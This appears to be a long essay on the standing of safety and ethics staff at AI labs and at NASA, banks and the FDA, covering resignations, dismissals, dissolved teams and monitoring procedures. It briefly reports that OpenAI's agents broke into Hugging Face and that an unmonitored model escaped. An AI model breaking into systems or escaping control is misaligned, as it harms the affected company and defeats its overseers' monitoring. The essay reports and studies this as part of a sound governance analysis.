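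In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. Its framework requires safeguards during development for models at that level, so the company slowed work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model over cyber risk.

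OpenAI was also responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

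This is good evidence that a safety framework can place a real burden on a company. OpenAI reported considerable expense and research delays, and estimated that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. But the case doesn't show how much authority safety staff had. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that the company hasn't said who made the August decision. The executives may have wanted the delay as much as their advisers did. A case in which advisers recommended stopping and executives wanted to continue would be better evidence of the advisers' authority.

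OpenAI's new monitoring procedure gives staff more direct power. When the system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous. This power is useful only where monitoring is running. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

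In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A right to approve releases also has little value if a product team can go ahead without asking. The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, which Microsoft first denied and then confirmed.

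Anthropic has published some of its failures to follow its own policy. A 2024 review found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others, which could have made models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Publishing the lapses allowed outsiders to criticise them, but the company was still judging itself. It now plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year.

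None of these cases shows a safety officer overruling a chief executive. The officers may still have authority, since a product team may test a model properly before asking for approval if it knows an officer would otherwise reject it. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often reviewers ask for changes, how often executives reject their advice and how long the resulting delays last.

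### Whether safety staff should have a veto

One objection to giving a safety officer a strong veto is that it would slow decisions, including good ones. The officer would be blamed for approving a product that caused harm but get little credit for approving a useful one, and so might reject too much. This reverses the usual problem with promotions, in which product staff gain more from launching products than from preventing harm. Deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to the board would limit the delay. Executives who disagreed with the officer would also have to explain why in an appeal.

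A separate safety office can also lose touch with technical work. Its staff may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and engineers who fear a rejection may tell them as little as possible. Embedding safety staff in research teams would help them learn about problems sooner but might make them reluctant to block their colleagues' work. A company could embed the people who look for problems and give the veto to someone outside the product team.

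Other employees may also stop worrying about safety if they think it is the veto holder's job. Ali and colleagues found that even where ethics staff had no veto, some product teams treated ethics as somebody else's problem and tried to hand over all the work, although only those teams understood their models well enough to do it. The best response is to make developers responsible for showing that a model is safe, and to have the veto holder judge their evidence. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

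Competition is another argument against strict rules. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that replaced the original promise to pause, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics can reply that any lab, even the least careful, could use this argument to justify continuing. Anthropic partly answers them by promising to delay as long as necessary if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

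Anthropic's argument is about when a company should stop, not who inside it should decide. A safety officer with a veto could take competitors into account and still allow a release. The officer's advantage over a product executive would be having less to gain from the launch, as long as the officer's pay and promotion didn't depend on it.

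## Departures and dissolved teams

Safety and ethics staff have left the leading AI companies in several well-publicised waves, most of them at OpenAI. Some resigned in protest, and employers dismissed others. Companies also dissolved several teams in reorganisations but kept many of their members. No lab publishes turnover by kind of work, so outsiders can't say whether safety staff generally leave faster than capabilities staff. At OpenAI in 2024, the group working on long-term safety probably lost people faster than the company as a whole.

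### What a departure can express

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation is getting worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives them more time to try to change it.

Outsiders learn little from an unexplained departure, which becomes a protest only when the person says why they left. Staff can also protest without resigning. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier labs published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked for the freedom to criticise their employers and a way to raise concerns anonymously.

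Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go. Suppose ten of a lab's 50 safety researchers would openly oppose a reckless launch, and eight of them resign. The team loses 16% of its staff but 80% of its likely objectors. Turnover may fall the following year, because few of the remaining staff are unhappy enough to leave.

Hirschman also noted that some people can't fully exit an organisation, because its conduct will affect them wherever they go. A researcher who thinks a lab might cause a global catastrophe is in this position. Such people have a reason to stay while they have any chance of influence, but he warned that they can stay too long, convinced that things would be even worse without them.

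Dismissals and reorganisations should be considered separately from resignations because the employer makes the decision. A dismissal may show what a company won't tolerate, if outsiders can establish the real reason for it. Companies may also reorganise teams without anyone leaving.

### Google and Microsoft, 2020–2023

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says that she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and didn't meet the company's standard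 for publication.

Mitchell then used automated scripts to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. That year, Gebru told VentureBeat that ethics work inside companies like Google wasn't possible without strong labour and whistleblower protections, while Mitchell still thought it was.

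Google moved its AI ethics team into a larger responsible AI group under another executive, Marian Croak, and said in May 2021 that it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A company can employ more ethics researchers after a dispute while making it clear that it will accept only limited criticism from them.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, it had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in October 2022, and in March 2023 it laid off the remaining seven or so as part of 10,000 job cuts. The company said it was still committed to responsible AI and had been adding people to its product teams and its central Office of Responsible AI. But Platformer obtained a recording of the 2022 reorganisation meeting, in which an executive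 described very strong pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

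The last condition made the pledge smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and reserved 20,000 of them for the team. If it had a million chips four years later and the team still had 20,000, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2%, but OpenAI would have kept its promise.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team never received the 20% of computing power it had been promised and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, had resigned earlier that month. Sutskever left on friendly terms, but Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had about 20 members, and said that spreading its work across the research organisation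 would help the company meet its safety goals. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Leike, who blamed OpenAI when he left in 2024, joined Anthropic. Co-founder John Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment work from him, then left for Anthropic the same year, after less than three months in the role. Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself, not because of a lack of support from OpenAI.

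In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers linked to the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had told him it was firing him, instead of giving him a warning, because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

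Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, also left that April. Fortune (2024) interviewed him in August about the other departures. He suspected that many of his colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI but not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over publication. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

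Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, raised a similar complaint when he left in October 2024. He said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). He also thought outsiders would take his warnings more seriously if he worked for a non-profit, because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. He was otherwise polite about OpenAI. The company moved the rest of his AGI Readiness team to other groups.

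### February 2026

People resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI within days of each other in February 2026, and news coverage often grouped the resignations together, although the two best-known people who left had different complaints. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers at both labs leaving work on safety guardrails.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in a farewell letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example of a decision he opposed. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned because the company was starting to test advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would eventually use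 what people told the chatbot in confidence to manipulate them. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations.

The same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to explain its mission to employees and the public. Despite its name, the team did little of the technical work that researchers call alignment. Its six or seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. That explanation is plausible here, since nobody is known to have lost their job and the team had no role in approving models.

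Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in the same week. Both worked on capabilities, and their exits meant that half of the company's 12 founders had left. A list of only that week's safety departures would omit these senior capabilities researchers.

### OpenAI's reorganisations in July and August

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job and about five at the company. The merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

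Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, presents the new executive as Heidecke's replacement. Stan, in a fuller account, reports that Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job temporarily while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. The post of head of safety systems therefore survived the merger, under an executive also responsible for research.

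A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July (repeated in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and OpenAI had advertised for someone to lead that work only seven months earlier. OpenAI disputed the report, saying the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

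Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI moved some of the team's members and kept a smaller group under the same name. OpenAI continued the assessments, since it judged Astra's hacking abilities in August, but it's unclear how many specialists remained or whether they had as much influence as before.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving AI, and that people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

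Fortune's headline refers to what Coxon saw in three years at "the lab", but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later, as models became harder to monitor. His resignation is therefore evidence of what a well-informed person expected, but he didn't allege specific misconduct at Anthropic.

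Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so his warning is hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which his posts also criticised, so he was risking money there too. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, though his forecast could still be wrong.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon combined exit with voice, while Hubinger used voice alone. Anthropic evidently allowed a senior safety researcher to say this in public, which is evidence against the idea that its staff must leave before they can speak out.

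Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the resignation. It had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon's posts may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI was already facing demands for outside scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

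### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had managed safety programmes and coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up.

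OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had repeatedly broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not publish the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

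Each of the three described a different conversation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any.
- Wang said the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.

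Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of an article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring Astra. They said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to limit METR's access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

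OpenAI's statements leave METR's role in the dismissals unclear. Forlini reports that the company did not link them to communication with METR. But according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the mishandling of information "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

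Both sides could be telling the truth about the rules. Suppose a written policy requires approval before anyone sends an internal document to an outsider, but safety staff have ignored it for a year with their managers' knowledge. A researcher who sends a document without approval breaks a clear policy but follows normal practice. The dismissal would look retaliatory if colleagues who shared similar documents but raised no concerns had kept their jobs. OpenAI hasn't released the evidence needed for that comparison.

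Supporting a slowdown was evidently not enough to get someone fired. Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and there is no sign that the company dismissed the rest. This is weak evidence that OpenAI tolerated such support, because firing hundreds of people would be far harder than firing three.

Google's case against Mitchell and OpenAI's case against Aschenbrenner also concerned the handling of information. Safety and ethics researchers may break confidentiality rules more often because their work involves outside experts. These rules can also be so broad that an employer can find a breach by almost anyone it wants to remove. In either case, clear written rules for sharing material with evaluators would protect staff and make a pretext easier to spot.

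### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, David Robinson published an essay in the Atlantic explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had left the previous week, so he probably didn't resign because of the dismissals.

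Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and wanted AI labs to be as rigorous as nuclear power stations. The Chinese news outlet Yicai summarises his criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems in use and improving the safeguards. The usual defence is that no laboratory test can anticipate everything users will do. Robinson objected that mistakes become more serious as models become more capable. The next update is soon enough to fix a flaw that makes a chatbot rude, but not one that lets an agent break into another company, because the fix can't undo the break-in.

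OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because for years he helped write the company's public account of its safety work. As with Coxon, though, his essay is one person's judgement and can't show how many of his colleagues agreed.

### Whether safety staff leave faster

A list of departures can't show that safety staff are unusually likely to leave. Every fast-growing company loses people, and journalists are more likely to report a safety researcher's resignation than that of an engineer who trains models. A fair comparison needs the share of the initial safety staff and of the initial capabilities staff who left over the same period.

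The closest thing to a figure for safety departures is Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 during 2024. That is a 47% drop, so "nearly half" is accurate if his numbers are right. But he had left OpenAI in April and was recalling a group with no official membership. His figure is also a net change, so if OpenAI hired three people for this work in the same months, 17 must have left the group. Some of them may have moved to other jobs at OpenAI. Public information broadly supports his account, since eight people who had worked on alignment or governance had left by the middle of May, including the two whom OpenAI dismissed.

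Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports retention rates for company staff as a whole, which the venture capital firm SignalFire published in 2025. The rates cover employees hired over the previous two years.

| Company | Share of recent hires retained |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

If SignalFire followed people for a full two years after they joined, OpenAI's 67% retention rate means about 18% left each year. If it counted everyone hired during those two years, most had been there for less time, and the annual rate was nearer 35%. At those rates, between five and eleven people would leave a group of 30 in a year. The AGI safety group shrank by 14 in less than a year, so it probably lost people faster than OpenAI as a whole.

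SignalFire's figures still don't allow a comparison with capabilities researchers, because they cover a longer period and don't separate those researchers from other staff. OpenAI was also losing senior capabilities staff. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left in September 2024, and her new company had hired 20 people from OpenAI by February 2025. Those 20 may have been a large or small share of the people who trained OpenAI's best models.

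Differences in retention between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's high retention may reflect satisfaction with its approach to safety, but rapid hiring can also raise the figure if SignalFire counted all recent hires. At a company where 20% of staff leave each year, about 95% of people hired three months ago would still be there, compared with 80% of people hired a year ago. Nolan reports that DeepMind has agreements barring some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, which may keep people who would otherwise leave. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, but many of them may have moved for better pay or a rising share price.

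Whether OpenAI's safety staff left at a higher rate than its other employees in 2026 depends almost entirely on who counts as safety staff. Between July and early October, six employees in safety or ethics jobs left publicly: Heidecke, Robinson, the three dismissed researchers and Chloe Bakalar, the company's only dedicated ethicist. At company-wide departure rates, a group would lose about 5% to 10% of its members in three months.

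| Size of OpenAI's safety staff | Losses expected in three months | Known departures |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25 (McAleese's count) | 1–3 | 6 (24%) |
| 200 (Olson's count) | 10–20 | 6 (3%) |

By McAleese's count, safety staff were leaving several times faster than their colleagues, but this exaggerates the rate because McAleese's definition of safety staff would probably exclude Bakalar and perhaps others among the six who left. The known departures were fewer than expected for Olson's larger count of 200, which understates the rate because most people who leave a staff of that size never appear in the news. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, called Bakalar the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave, which shows how easily a list of safety departures can grow by including people who work in ethics.

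### Dissolving a team or integrating it

When a company closes a safety or ethics team, it usually says that the work will continue elsewhere. Critics tend to see the closure as a loss of standing for the work. Speaking to VentureBeat in 2021, Gebru and Mitchell both saw merit in independent teams and in staff who work close to a product. An independent team can publish unwelcome findings, while staff close to a product can catch problems before launch. Gebru wanted companies to have both, and worried that a company could point to an independent team as proof of its concern while ignoring the team's advice.

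Some companies have tried to combine the two. Sony set up a research team on fairness and transparency alongside a headquarters ethics office that assessed AI products from every business unit. Salesforce moved its ethics office from its equality department to its product organisation to give ethics a larger part in product design. The move would sound like a demotion if it were described only as the closure of an office in the equality department.

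The two readings of a dissolved team make different predictions, which outsiders can partly check:

| Evidence | If the work lost standing | If the company integrated it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Many leave or move to unrelated work | Most stay and keep doing safety or ethics |
| Computing power | Falls, or promised amounts never arrive | Stays the same or rises |
| Reporting line | Leads to a manager rewarded mainly for launches | Leads to someone with authority over launches and responsibility for harm |
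| Published work | Dries up after existing projects finish | Continues, with authors from more teams |

Microsoft's staff numbers fit integration better than a loss of standing. Two months after the layoffs, the company said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, and a year later the total was more than 400. But these totals don't show whether anyone still did the closed team's job of turning general principles into product designs. At OpenAI, the departure in 2024 of both Superalignment leaders and about half of the long-term safety staff fits a loss of standing much better. The members of the Mission Alignment team stayed at OpenAI, but it's unclear how much of their old work they still do.

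The Superalignment team was reportedly failing to get its promised share of computing power before Leike resigned, which also suggests that it had lost standing while it was still a separate unit. That loss may have led to its later dissolution. Having a dedicated team and a public promise from the company wasn't enough to secure resources. OpenAI hasn't published the safety organisation's computing budget before and after the 2026 merger, so the merger's effect on its standing can't be judged in the same way.

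The reporting line is the most contested part of that merger. Glaese is responsible for both research progress and safety, and may settle conflicts between them before they reach anyone more senior. A separate head of safety could take such a disagreement to the chief executive. But an executive who controls research can change a training run directly, while a separate safety head might only be able to request the change. The new structure didn't prevent OpenAI from slowing work on Astra for safety reasons about a month after the merger. However, the break-in at Hugging Face had put the company under unusual pressure, so a disagreement without that pressure would be a better test.

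Changes to research teams show up late in publications. In June 2024, weeks after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI published a major interpretability paper whose authors included Sutskever and Leike, although both had left. The paper was evidence of what the old team had achieved. OpenAI's later studies of how to monitor models' reasoning are better evidence that alignment research survived. Even steady publication can hide a change in who does the work. In September 2026 OpenAI published its proposal to require documented safety cases for frontier training runs. Within weeks it had dismissed Wang, who had helped to lead its safety-case programme.

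## Safety and ethics staff in spaceflight, banking, medicines and genomics

Governments and companies employed separate safety or ethics staff long before frontier labs did. Four well-documented cases are NASA's Space Shuttle, large American banks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Human Genome Project. In most of them, the staff could give advice but depended on someone else for money, information or permission to act. Only the banking research compares many organisations. Banks with stronger risk management tended to have smaller losses, but the research doesn't establish whether one caused the other.

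| Case | Who employed the staff | Pay | Could they stop a decision? | What happened to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | NASA, largely with money from the programmes they checked | Government scales | Rarely in practice | Two Shuttles lost, in 1986 and 2003 |
| Banks | The banks themselves | Chief risk officers' basic pay averaged 31% of the chief executive's total | Depended on the bank | Smaller losses where risk management was stronger |
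| Medicines | The FDA centre that approved the drugs | Federal scales | No | Vioxx stayed on sale for four years after a major warning sign |
| Genomics | Mostly universities, with grants from the project's funders | Academic salaries | No | Some effect on law, little on the pace of sequencing |

### NASA before the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its 1986 report to NASA's "silent safety program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to NASA's teleconference with the booster's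 manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, the night before the launch.

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, together about a third of a full-time job. Many more people did safety work at NASA's regional centres, but at the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. Marshall's safety workforce also shrank after NASA declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, even though flights were increasing.

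The safety staff missed a clear pattern. NASA found damage to the O-rings in this type of joint, or gas leaking past them, on only one of the first nine Shuttle flights but on more than half of the next sixteen. Nobody analysed the trend, though Marshall's head of reliability later told the commission that it "just jumps off the page" once the data are put together. The commission thought an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident.

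More independence might not have been enough, because the safety staff also made mistakes. In 1983 the safety director at NASA's Johnson centre proposed cutting back the problem reports that Marshall had to send to the Shuttle's programme managers, to streamline the system. The strongest objections to the Challenger launch came from Thiokol's engineers, who understood the seals but whose managers overruled them. NASA needed people who had both the engineers' knowledge and the authority to stop a launch.

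### Columbia and the independent technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA and have authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but didn't give its leader that authority. The regional safety offices still got most of their money from the programmes they checked.

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that programmes were "buying" safety services from NASA's centres. A programme's budget therefore affected how much checking it received, and its managers were paying the people who checked their work. One official at Johnson Space Center advised the Shuttle programme on safety and also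 ran the review that was meant to give headquarters an independent view of the programme.

NASA's headquarters safety office had to sign a certificate before each Shuttle launch, but this gave it little control because its staff couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. In meetings, the programme's managers almost always had more information than the safety staff. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought managers should have had to prove that the Shuttle was safe.

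The board also found that safety careers at NASA had lost prestige. A more likely reason than pay is that NASA had repeatedly cut safety engineers' jobs and moved much of the work to contractors. Warwick reported on the aviation news site FlightGlobal that the Shuttle's budget and workforce fell by 40% in the 1990s. The board did not blame pay, and NASA's safety engineers were on the same government pay scales as its other engineers.

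To fix the problem, the board proposed an independent technical authority that would be in charge of the engineering rules and decide when to allow exceptions. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check that each Shuttle was ready to launch.

Suppose a rule forbids launching when the booster seals are colder than 12°C. If the safety staff are only advisers, the programme manager can listen to them and then waive the rule. With a technical authority, the launch can't go ahead unless the authority agrees to waive it. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the Shuttle's 4,222 critical items, whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

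The board took the idea partly from the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. These comparisons are only suggestive. Military and commercial rockets differ in much more than who checks them, and the board chose organisations with good safety records without looking for ones that had independent checks and failed anyway.

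NASA adopted a version of the technical authority, and the Shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reform worked. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in losses, and at that rate the chance of 22 more flights without a loss was about two in three even without the reform. NASA had also completed 87 flights in a row between the two accidents, under the arrangements the board condemned.

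### Risk officers at American banks

Banks provide better evidence because there are many of them, and listed banks publish their results and the pay of their top executives. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups that held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. The final version of the article appeared in 2013. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each bank:

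- whether it had a chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was one of the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

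Ellul and Yerramilli combined these measures into a risk management index using the first principal component, the method that Ren and colleagues later used to build a capabilities score for AI models. Some of the pay figures are guesses, because companies only have to disclose the pay of their five highest-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that any other risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth. The index also doesn't record whether the risk officer could block a trade.

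Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days), which averaged 4.7%. When they compared different banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to a fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower, equivalent to a fall of about 4.1%. Banks with a high index before the 2007–08 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

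Strong risk management may not have caused these results, because cautious banks might both take fewer risks and appoint powerful risk officers. Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for lasting differences in culture, but a new chief executive could still reduce risk and promote the risk officer in the same year.

To deal with this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index in later years from how much the index had risen at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, after Russia's financial crisis. They reasoned that reforms at similar banks might push a bank to strengthen its risk staff, but shouldn't otherwise affect its losses years later. The link between the index and tail risk still held. However, banks of similar size also face similar laws and supervisors, which could have reduced their risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded only that changes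 in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain their findings.

Some of the results were weaker. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with a high index owned fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. In the later version, that finding was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

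Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither was significantly linked to tail risk. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. Raising the risk officer's pay may therefore do little to reduce risk unless the board also oversees it well.

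The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a more direct test. It led to rules that made banks with more than $10 billion in assets set up a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion appoint a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that didn't. It found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. One possible reason discussed in the paper is that banks treated the rules as a nuisance and complied in name only.

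The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one can't explain why some did better than others that year. The officer's position may matter more. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

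RMA's *Rising to the Risks of a Changed Industry*, a survey of risk officers by their trade body, notes that one bank had gone without a chief risk officer for an extended period before it failed. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. But it did have one when it bought many of the long-term bonds that later ruined it. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions. Filling the vacancy sooner might not have stopped them.

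### Drug approval and drug safety at the FDA

The FDA is a regulator, so its safety staff didn't work for the companies whose products they checked. But its drug centre had a similar division. The Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve medicines, while a much smaller Office of Drug Safety looked for harm once they were on sale.

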